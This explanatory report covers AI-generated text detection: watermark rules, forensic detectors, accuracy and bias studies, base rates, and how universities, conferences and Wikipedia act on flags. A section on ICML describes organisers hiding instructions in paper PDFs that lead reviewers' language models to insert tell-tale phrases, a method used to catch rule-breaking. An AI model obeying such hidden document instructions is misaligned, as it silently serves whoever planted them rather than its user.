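Companies that signed the code have criticised the rules behind it. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026), Google's head of EU policy, worries that the rules could add regulatory complexity while the technology is still developing, and confuse people with overlapping labels and legal notices. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations". John Gruber, at Daring Fireball, won't accept any loss of quality for the sake of a mark.

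The Commission responds that the duty is already flexible. Providers can take costs into account, and may use lighter marking, or none, in narrow cases where the benefit would be small. Smaller companies get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines. The code adds no obligations to those in the Act, according to the Commission's web page on the code, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years. Uuk reports that a Commission spokesperson also rejected the claim that watermarking makes AI writing worse.

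Massin's point about clutter is fair against visible labels, which the Act requires of publishers and other deployers, but it hardly applies to an invisible mark. Gruber's objection is weak where the watermark leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. Cost is also a weak objection for large providers. In tests of SynthID-Text, the watermark added well under 1% to the time per token, and running the detector, testing and documentation probably cost more.

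The limits of the technology are a more serious objection. The required mark identifies only long, lightly edited text from cooperative companies, and it mostly benefits experts. It is still worth requiring where compliance is easy, because many people who use a chatbot make no effort to hide it, and nobody can add the mark afterwards. The requirement is harder to defend for a five-person company running its own open-weight model, which has to maintain a watermark and a free detector that hardly anyone will use. A shared detector, one of the options for February 2027, would help such a company more than any reduction in its fines.

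## Detecting text that carries no mark

An editor who receives an article from an unknown contributor can't count on finding a watermark, but a forensic detector examines only the words. The best forensic detectors now catch about as much unedited AI text as OpenAI's watermark detector does and wrongly flag far fewer human writers, although the drafters of the EU's code judged the technology immature. Their accuracy can fall sharply when a new model comes out or when someone edits the text, and the person relying on the result gets no warning.

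### Scoring how predictable a text is

Early forensic detectors ran a text through a language model and recorded the probability, p, that the model gave each token given the tokens before it. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over all the tokens, and it is low when the text is predictable. If four tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.25 and 0.8, the average (in natural logarithms) is 0.60. If the writer replaces the first with a word whose probability is 0.001, the average rises to 2.16. People choose unlikely words more often than models do, so a low score is evidence that a model wrote the text.

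It is weak evidence, because the score also depends on the subject and the genre. A standard contract is predictable whoever typed it, and a model asked for a story about something very odd will produce surprising words. *DetectGPT* (2023) therefore compared each passage with slightly altered versions of itself. A second model makes many small rewrites, and the detector computes

d = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

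where x is the passage and each x̃ is a rewrite. Text that a model generated tends to sit near a peak of that model's probabilities, so most changes make it less likely and d is positive. For human writing, d tends to be near zero. The method assumes access to the model that wrote the text, which an editor seldom has, and it needs a fresh score for every rewrite. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) removed the repeated scoring by making the comparison token by token.

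*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024) uses two models to account for the effect of subject matter on how surprising a text is. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to the other over the same text. Suppose an AI-written council report has a log-perplexity of 2.0 and a cross-perplexity of 2.5, while an AI-written ghost story scores 3.2 and 4.0. The story is much more surprising, but both ratios are 0.8. A person's report on the same council meeting might score 2.5 on both measures, a ratio of 1. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) explains that the detector flags any text whose ratio is below a threshold, which the user sets to give a chosen false positive rate.

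These methods are now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite scientific abstracts. At a 1% false positive rate, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version.

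### Training a classifier on matched pairs

The leading commercial detectors learn from examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) describes how the company Pangram trains a neural network on human texts and AI "mirrors" of them. The mirror of a short restaurant review, for example, is an AI-written review with similar content, so the network can't succeed just by learning that reviews are human and essays are not. Pangram then runs the trained network on a large pool of human writing and collects the texts it wrongly flags as AI-generated. It generates mirrors of those texts too and trains the network again, so the second round concentrates on the human writing that most resembles AI writing.

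Buyers can't always tell which kind of detector they are getting. The research organisation Epoch AI describes GPTZero, another leading product, as relying on perplexity and "burstiness", how much perplexity varies across a text, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes it as a neural classifier trained on human and AI texts. The difference matters to schools because perplexity was the suspected cause of the best-known case of detector bias.

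By late 2026 general-purpose chatbots could also detect AI-generated text. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single document and asked who had written it, with no web access or reference texts. This used to work badly. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) compared 15 models as detectors and found that GPT-4o flagged comparatively many human texts, while most of the newest models made few errors on either human or AI text. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents at $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 with Pangram.

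A chatbot can also give reasons for its verdict, which a writer can dispute, but plausible reasons can be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models existed. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 35% when it used that argument about human work that a model had rewritten. An institution that checks text this way could also unmask an anonymous author. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer behind 55% of about 15,000 unpublished, anonymous conference reviews.

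### How accurate the best detectors are

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), by two University of Chicago economists, is the most cited independent test. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres, from Amazon reviews averaging 80 words to novel excerpts averaging 967, and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart to every passage. Their headline error rates use thresholds tuned on those same passages, separately for each genre. This makes the detectors look more accurate than they would be in practice, because real users don't have the correct labels for the text they are checking and so can't tune thresholds on it. The table below uses the results at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

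Newer tests cover newer models. Epoch AI ran detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 pre-2022 passages of about 500 words by 99 published authors, and on 297 passages that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from plain prompts. Desai and colleagues pooled 36,427 documents, averaging about 750 words, from 24 public collections. These included 9,687 English texts they were confident people had written. One of Desai's co-authors works at Pangram.

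| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Plain AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7%, depending on the model |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| | GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 |
| | Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 |
| Desai and colleagues | Pangram | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |
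| | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 of 9,687 | 3% |

Smaller tests had similar results. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all 200 human and 200 AI texts, and *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked Pangram first and GPTZero second among seven detectors. Some people can also identify AI text accurately. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), the majority vote of five frequent chatbot users misclassified only 1 of 300 articles, though a platform could hardly hire enough such readers.

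A detector that wrongly flags none of n human-written texts could still have a false positive rate as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). That upper limit is 0.6% for Epoch AI's 495 passages and 0.03% for the 9,687 texts. Even a rate of 0.03% could mean thousands of wrong flags a day on a large platform.

Testers also have to use old human writing, because they can't be sure that anything published since 2022 was written without AI help. This leaves out today's writers, who have spent years reading AI prose and may have started to write like it. On 812 news articles too recent to be in any tested model's training data, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged as AI-written 0.5% that Pangram classified as human, but no one can say how many of those flags were mistakes.

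Detection worked better on very short texts than the watermarking results would suggest. On passages under 50 words, about the length of the two sentences a resident quoted from the council article, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human texts in any genre and caught nearly all the AI texts. It missed 22% of the news passages by Claude Opus 4, but the reported rates imply there were only nine of those. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages this short. The test included only around 160 human passages, so the result justifies further testing but not a rule that relies on detection at 50 words.

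Jabarian and Imas also propose a way to compare detectors that suits procurement rules. The buyer sets a cap on false positives, such as 0.5%, adjusts each detector's threshold on known human texts until it meets the cap, and then compares how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5% cap without missing much more AI text. A cap is better than a required "accuracy", which lets a vendor make up for falsely flagging human text by catching more AI text.

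### New models, edited drafts and humanised text

Detectors do much worse on some text that isn't in the table. Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram on 400 rewritten abstracts from each of 23 model versions. Each model had reduced the original to its key points and then expanded those into a new abstract. Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labeled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites fully human, and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences. Pangram retired the tested version at the end of September 2026, and its successor may do better.

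To find out why, they trained their own detectors as each new version appeared. In 18 of 20 cases, a detector trained on a company's earlier models caught at least 85% of the next model's rewrites. In the other two, the rate fell to 27% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. A detector's age alone was a poor guide to how well it worked. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models also caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites, so updating a detector can make it miss older text.

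Running a separate detector for every model version caught nearly all the AI text but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, though each detector alone flagged 1%. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. An institution that relies on a detector should therefore record which version it used and test it again after each major model release. Comparing a new model's vocabulary with that of older models, which requires only a sample of the new model's output, could show which releases to test first.

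Experts disagree about how to classify text that a person wrote and a model polished. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even if the model changed only 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only if the editing exceeds a threshold. The best general-purpose models labelled about 80% of polished texts as AI prose, and whether the rest are errors depends on the definition.

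In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Neither detector flagged any of the 2013–15 originals. A reader therefore can't tell from a detector score whether a researcher wrote her abstract and had a model polish it or had the model write it. The prompt allowed more than grammar correction, so these figures don't show how often a spellchecked essay would be flagged.

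Software may also be able to detect AI-generated ideas in text that a person wrote. When people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as AI-generated in 98% of a small sample, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. One small set of stories is too little evidence for a rule, but if results like Fable's hold for essays, a teacher could check for an AI outline behind a student's own sentences, which no watermark can reveal.

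"Humanisers" are products that rewrite AI text so that it passes as human, and studies conflict on how well they evade detectors. In the Chicago test, Pangram still caught nearly all longer humanised passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. A year later, Karr and colleagues tested a different humaniser on short scientific abstracts and found that Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96%. The studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the conflicting results, and Karr and colleagues didn't check whether the humanised abstracts still made scientific sense. Simply imitating a particular author's style also helped AI text evade detection in Epoch AI's test, where the three detectors missed 10% to 18% of such text overall and 24% to 29% of the scientific passages.

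Most of these failures involve scientific prose. If a vendor advertises "97% detection", a school should expect a lower rate on a 200-word abstract, and a very low one against a student who pays for a good humaniser. Students who openly used a chatbot to polish their own work are the most likely to be flagged.

### Bias against particular writers

The concern that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language comes mostly from one experiment. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the American ones, according to *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026). The likely cause was low perplexity, since writers with smaller vocabularies choose more predictable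 words.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) reports that the false positive rate fell to 11.6% when the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the students' word choices. The AI edits therefore made the essays look more human to the detectors. Simplifying the word choices in the American essays raised the rate, according to the thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

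Later tests have not found a general bias of this kind. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech with three types of detector, one of them commercial, and found no systematic disadvantage for non-native writers. The non-native essays in their sample were less predictable than the native ones, probably because grammatical errors make text harder for a model to predict. Schnell also cites a study of essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for postgraduate applicants, in which purpose-built detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no such bias.

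Genre can affect a detector's accuracy more than the writer's native language does. The simplest of the Czech detectors treated essays by native and non-native speakers alike, but it wrongly flagged 80% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. It had not been trained on thesis abstracts.

To isolate the effect of style, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 freely available detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after a native-speaking editor corrected them. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple word-ranking score. Editing, which made the English sound more native, raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% but lowered that of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17% to 8%. One of the researchers works for the company that did the editing, and they tested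 no commercial detector.

The 2023 figure should not be used against a 2026 product, but these studies don't show that every product is unbiased, because none of them repeats the original comparison in English with current commercial detectors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) says that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, reported a significant difference only for texts under its 300-word minimum. The paper also raises the possibility of bias against autistic writers, though the evidence so far is anecdotal. Before buying a detector, a school could reasonably ask the vendor for false positive rates by language background and text length.

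### What "98%" means

In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado, an American company, of advertising its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate when independent testing put it at 53% on general-purpose text. Random guessing would score 50% on an even mix of human and AI texts. Workado's claim covered all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to the Federal Register (2025). The company said it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing.

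The case ended in a settlement, and the law firm FKKS dates the final order to 28 August 2025. Under the order, Workado may not make claims about its detectors' effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. The FTC was able to act under the ordinary ban on deceptive advertising, without an AI-specific law. The order sets no minimum accuracy and binds only Workado, but other vendors can see the risk of advertising an accuracy figure measured on one genre of text to customers who check another.

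Even an honest accuracy figure doesn't tell a teacher how likely it is that a flagged essay came from a machine. That also depends on the base rate. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and somebody runs it on 10,000 texts:

| AI-written texts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 950 | 90 | 91% |
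| 100 (1%) | 95 | 99 | 49% |

Both rows use the same detector. In the second, more than half of the people it flags are innocent, because there are 9,900 human writers it could wrongly flag. In general, a flag multiplies the odds of AI authorship by the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. That ratio is 95 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become 95 to 99.

Cutting the false positive rate raises the ratio of correct to wrong flags by the same factor. At 0.01%, about what the best detectors achieved on old texts, the second row would have 95 correct flags and one wrong one. A lower detection rate reduces the ratio. If most of the AI texts came from a model whose output is hard to detect, and the detector caught only 20% of them, a 1% false positive rate would give 20 correct flags and 99 wrong ones.

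A detector's false positive rate can depend heavily on which verdicts are counted as AI use. GPTZero and Pangram can return "mixed" as well as "AI" and "human", and GPTZero also reports a confidence level. When *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) counted GPTZero's mixed and less confident verdicts as AI use, the false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold. Checking several essays from each applicant also raises the chance of a false flag. If the false positive rate were 1% per essay and errors were independent, an honest applicant with eight essays would have a 7.7% chance of at least one flag.

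A detector may also label a single essay "98% AI-generated." Schnell points out that this number could be the probability that a machine wrote the essay, the share of sentences that look machine-written, or a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage. The probability depends on an assumed base rate, and a rate assumed for a test set that is half AI text will be wrong for most classrooms. A rule that lets anyone act on such a number should require the vendor to state what it measures.

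### Is reliable detection possible in principle?

In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detection must fail as models come to write more like people. Their argument uses two quantities:

- **Total variation (TV)** measures how far apart human and AI writing are. For every possible text, take the difference between its probability under human writing and under AI writing, ignore the sign, add up the differences and halve the total. The result is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.
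- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose 60% of AI texts and 40% of human texts contain a certain turn of phrase, and the texts don't differ in any other way. TV is then half of 0.2 + 0.2, which is 0.2. No detector's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. With TV at 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Adding up this limit over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the bound

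AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

which is 0.68 for a TV of 0.2. A cleverer detector can't beat this, because the missing information isn't in the text.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the bound in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* but object that it covers only one sample, while a social media account offers many. If a machine wrote all 100 posts on an account, about 60 should contain the phrase, compared with about 40 if people like those in the example wrote them. Flagging accounts with more than 50 such posts would miss about 3% of the machines and wrongly flag about 2% of the people. As long as the TV for a single post is above zero, the TV for the whole collection approaches 1 as posts accumulate, and so does AUROC. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so, as with watermarks, halving the difference quadruples the evidence needed. A longer text can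 help in the same way.

The mathematics on both sides is sound, and Schnell sees no contradiction between them, but the two sides differ over which situation is realistic. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that all the samples come from one source, whereas many people use AI for only some posts. The simplest version of their argument also treats each sample as an independent draw from human writing in general, but an account's posts come from one person. If that person uses the telltale phrase 60% of the time, another hundred posts will only strengthen the false result. This is a serious problem for any school that treats a second flag on the same student as confirmation.

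Schnell adds that there is no single distribution of human writing or of AI writing. A child's exam answer and a lawyer's letter have little in common, and each model, prompt and round of editing produces different text. The total variation distance (TV) can therefore be close to 1 for one pair of human and AI distributions and small for another.

For plain AI text, measurements have partly settled the dispute. A detector can catch 97% of AI texts and flag almost no human ones only if TV is at least about 0.97 for that collection. So in November 2026, despite three years of rapid improvement, models' plain output was still statistically far from ordinary human writing. Detectors' failures on humanised text don't prove that TV is small there, since a better detector might find a difference, but Sadasivan and colleagues may still be right about deliberately disguised text.

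### Measuring how much AI text there is

A detector too unreliable to judge one person can still give a good estimate for a whole collection. In the second row of the base-rate table, the detector flags 194 of 10,000 texts, and about half of those flags are wrong. Anyone who knows its error rates can correct for them:

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

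The estimated share of AI text is therefore (0.0194 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01), or 1%, though this doesn't identify which texts a machine wrote. The correction needs accurate error rates, especially when AI text is rare. If the analyst wrongly believed the false positive rate was 0.5% instead of 1%, the estimate would be 1.5%.

Other methods estimate how much of a collection is AI-generated without judging individual texts. Liang and colleagues treat the words in a collection as a mixture of human and AI vocabulary and calculate which proportions fit best. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues look for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. If 2% of abstracts would normally contain a certain word and 9% now do, at least 7% of all the abstracts were probably written with AI help. The true share can be higher because AI-assisted abstracts don't all use the word.

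Nakajima and Mizuno cite results from both approaches. Up to 22% of the content of computer science papers showed signs of modification by a language model by September 2024, as did at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published that year. The biomedical figure was about 40% for some combinations of country and field.

Newer figures come from running commercial detectors on old and recent texts. Pangram flagged none of the 2013–15 abstracts collected by Karr and colleagues but 14.9% of those from 2023–25. The recent share ranged from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. GPTZero flagged 8.9% of the recent abstracts. The samples are small, about 80 to 95 abstracts per field, and stricter or looser treatment of edited text would change the totals.

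Two detectors can disagree about individual texts and still flag about the same share overall. When Russell and colleagues checked 1,000 newspaper articles with both Pangram and GPTZero, GPTZero did not flag 108 of the 500 that Pangram had flagged, and it flagged 10 of the 500 that Pangram had not. If the same proportions held for their whole collection, of which Pangram flagged about 9%, GPTZero would also flag about 9%. This comparison is rough because the 1,000 articles included none that Pangram had labelled as mixed.

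Trends over time need more caution than single estimates. If writers switch to a model the detector misses, the measured share of AI text falls even if the real share is rising. Methods based on vocabulary have the same weakness when a new model favours different words, and they will also count writing by people who have picked up a chatbot's vocabulary from reading its output. An agency that wants a reliable trend should recheck its older texts with each new version of the detector.

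A regulator can use these estimates to check whether a disclosure duty is working. If 2% of a journal's authors declare AI use but the estimate for its papers is 20%, most authors who use AI are not declaring it. The journal can learn this without accusing any of them.

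## Acting on suspected AI text in schools, journals and publishing

An estimate for a whole collection doesn't help a teacher decide what to do about a student whose essay has been flagged. Schools, journals and publishers don't need a new law to act on suspected AI text. They already choose which texts to mark, review or print, and they can refuse one because a machine wrote it, just as they can refuse one that arrives late. The harm from a mistake varies enormously. A student whom a university wrongly finds guilty can lose her degree, which is far worse than the single sale an author loses when a magazine wrongly rejects a story.

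A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Tell writers in advance which uses of AI they may make.
2. Choose a false positive rate that suits the penalty.
3. Treat a flag as a reason to look more closely.
4. Look for evidence that doesn't come from a detector.
5. Show the writer the evidence and listen to the answer.
6. Let somebody who took no part in the decision hear an appeal.

Careful universities already handle plagiarism in much this way. But unlike a plagiarised essay, an AI-written essay usually has no source to compare it with, so the decision has to depend more on the later steps.

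### The rule and the error rate

"No AI" is a poor rule because some students will think it bans grammar checkers and others will think it bans only chatbots that write the whole essay. Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, received a zero and academic probation after Turnitin's detector flagged a paper from autumn 2023. She said she had used only Grammarly, to correct spelling and punctuation. With a rule that listed the permitted uses, she would have known beforehand whether that was an offence.

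Two machine-learning conferences have set very different rules. For its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS required the text to be substantially human-written and allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes. The chairs reasoned that AI prose is often slick but can drift from what the authors meant. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let authors draft with a model if they disclosed it, and explained in advance what would happen in common situations. Authors can't guess which rule applies, so each institution has to spell out its own.

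The acceptable error rate depends on the penalty. An editor who uses a detector to decide which submissions to read last can accept a false positive rate of 1%. A university whose 20,000 students each hand in eight essays a year checks 160,000 texts, and if students wrote nearly all of them themselves, that rate produces about 1,600 wrongful flags. A rate of 0.01% would produce about 16, few enough to investigate each one properly.

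Too many investigations can themselves cause harm. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of suspected misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. One nursing student waited six months to be cleared, with results missing from her transcript while she applied for jobs. The university called the figures substantially overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

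### From a flag to a finding

In May 2023 an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted students' work into ChatGPT, asked whether it had written the text, and withheld grades when it answered yes. These answers were unreliable because ChatGPT had no record of what it had written for other people, and it often answered yes for text it hadn't written. The university later cleared several of the students, and one admitted using ChatGPT.

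Instructors who set Wikipedia editing as coursework take more care, according to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026). The organisation adopted Pangram's detector after testing it on years of old student work, where it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Whitney Lew James, who teaches first-year writing at the University of Notre Dame, still handles flagged work "very carefully". Some flags correctly identified AI text, but that text was already in the Wikipedia articles her students were editing. A teacher who relied on the detector alone would have punished students for text they had not added.

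Independent evidence can be a chatbot's reply left in the essay, a reference to an article that doesn't exist, or a real source that doesn't support the claim. Oliver Wunsch, an art historian at Boston College, told Wiki Education that he could always find some mismatch between a flagged passage and its sources. This is limited evidence of AI authorship, because he was looking hard at passages he already suspected, and students also misread sources without AI. But a teacher can mark an essay down for a false citation whoever wrote it, which is enough for many purposes. A second detector adds less evidence because it may react to the same habits of style.

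The writer should then see the evidence, preferably before a formal case begins. The University of California, Davis, investigated Louise Stivers in 2023 after Turnitin flagged her paper. It cleared her once she supplied time-stamped drafts, but she said she would still have to report the investigation when she applied to law schools. An informal meeting might have settled the matter without leaving a record. ABC reported that in the Australian cases the university asked students for handwritten notes and their internet search histories, so in practice they had to prove their innocence.

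An appeal is worth little if nobody can repeat the original check, so the school should keep the exact text it tested, the score and the detector's version. The person who hears the appeal also has to be free to reject the detector's result, because otherwise the outcome still depends on the same software.

### ICLR: penalties for invented references

ICLR faced these choices on a far larger scale, with 19,525 valid papers and 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference. In November 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that 15,899 of the reviews (21%) were fully AI-generated and that over half involved AI in some way. Emi works for Pangram, but the 21% is a credible estimate for the conference as a whole because Pangram's detector didn't label any of ICLR's human-written reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated.

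ICLR's organisers had let reviewers use a model for spelling and grammar, but having one write an entire review could break the conference's code of ethics. They still didn't punish people just because a text had been flagged. In its November response, the conference promised to act only where area chairs, the senior researchers overseeing the papers, found concrete evidence such as false claims or invented references.

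According to the conference's retrospective, ICLR ran two detectors on reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Requiring both detectors to agree reduces wrongful flags but lets more AI text through. The area chairs then treated the flag as one sign of a poor review, much like extreme brevity. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor work lose their place in the reviewer pool.

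Authors faced a harsher penalty, but for invented references, which people could check. Software searched for each submission's references in bibliographic databases and on the web. It made many mistakes, such as flagging a real paper because the authors had translated its title into English. An area chair therefore checked the flagged references, and the programme chairs checked them again, so at least three people looked at each submission. ICLR rejected every submission with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal errors. These were among the 779 papers, about 4% of submissions, that it rejected for breaking its rules on procedure or content.

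This is the best model here for most journals. It avoids arguments about who wrote a sentence, and it catches authors who invent references without AI. It works less well for reviews, because a review is a judgement. As Emi reports, the economist Alex Imas points out that judging the quality of an AI review takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. An area chair can establish in minutes that a reference doesn't exist, but will often miss a review that is plausible but shallow, and authors will then get a chatbot's opinion when they were promised a colleague's.

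### ICML: hidden instructions to catch reviewers

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) got much stronger evidence by planting it. For the 2026 conference, each reviewer worked under one of two policies. Policy A banned language models altogether, and Policy B let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). ICML's *LLM Policy* warned beforehand that reviewers who broke the rules could have their own papers rejected.

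The organisers drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. They added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, for language models to include both phrases in their reviews. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would usually include the two phrases.

Unlike with a forensic detector, a reviewer's first language or fondness for stock expressions makes little difference to this test, because the organisers draw the phrases at random. Suppose a human-written review contains ten of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among the ten is about (10/170,000)², or one in 289 million. Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one Policy A review at 0.0001. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden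 text.

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Policy A reviews caught | 795, about 1% of all reviews |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 |
| Reviewers caught in more than half their reviews and removed | 51 |
| Papers rejected | 497, about 2% of submissions |

The rejected papers belonged to 398 "reciprocal reviewers", people who review in return for having their own papers considered. The other 108 reviewers had no such paper to be rejected, so they received a much lighter penalty for the same offence. The rejections also penalised co-authors, who may have known nothing about the review. Removing the review and barring the reviewer from future conferences would have been fairer to co-authors, though probably a weaker deterrent.

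The trap missed most of the model use it was meant to catch. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in advance tests, but reviewers knew about the method for almost the whole review period and could easily avoid it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey afterwards in which 22.5% of Policy A reviewers admitted using a model. Some of them may have asked a chatbot to explain the paper and then written every word themselves, which hidden phrases can't detect. Under the more permissive Policy B, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use.

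Dudík also reports a randomised comparison of the two policies. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions, though reviews under Policy B were 5.5–7% longer. The result suggests that a ban nobody can enforce has little effect. It does not prove that AI reviews are harmless, because so many people broke the rules under both policies that the two groups' behaviour differed less than their rules did.

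Some reviewers objected when NeurIPS hid instructions in its papers in 2026 to catch AI-written reviews. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* quotes the computer scientist Sören Auer, who thinks that treating reviewers as suspects damages the trust reviewing depends on. Auer converts PDFs to Word, which made the hidden instruction visible. He at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the instruction. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replies that researchers gave that effort "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI tools.

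Both can be right, since honest reviewers also lose when others cheat. Auer's mistake raises the more practical objection. Organisers who plant instructions should tell reviewers what to do if they find one, and should check how a blind reviewer's screen reader handles the hidden text. They also need rare phrases, because one of the NeurIPS examples, "The claims of the paper", could appear in anybody's review.

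### Wikipedia: removing text without convicting the writer

Wikipedia's volunteers can't question most of the people who add text, and its rules have come to rely on deletions that others can reverse. The English-language edition tightened them in stages:

- **August 2025.** Administrators gained the power to delete plainly unreviewed machine-written articles without the usual week of discussion. One ground was a leftover chatbot reply such as "Here is your article about", according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*.
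- **24 November 2025.** A short guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), told editors not to use language models to generate new articles from scratch.
- **20 March 2026.** Editors accepted a ban on generating or rewriting any article content, as 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports. More than 40 had joined the discussion, and Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, describes the support as overwhelming.

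Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content has two exceptions. Editors may translate articles from other Wikipedias under separate guidance, and may use a model's suggestions for their own writing after checking them. The guideline at first allowed "refinements", but within days this was narrowed to "basic copyedits", the wording quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that the German-language edition had adopted its own ban in February, by a majority of almost two-thirds.

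Even a high detector score is not a valid ground for speedy deletion on Wikipedia. The rule requires clear signs such as a leftover chatbot reply, odd technical markup, or citations that don't exist or make no sense, according to *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林承志, 2026). Editors must also rule out innocent causes like typing errors and dead links, and one bad citation is not enough. The article's creator can object before the deletion and ask for a review after it.

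Sanctions against a person need more evidence than writing style, because some people write like language models, as Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models acknowledges. Wikipedia's AI Cleanup guide warns volunteers not to put much trust in their own impressions, since even heavy users of these models correctly judge whether an article is AI-generated only about 90% of the time.

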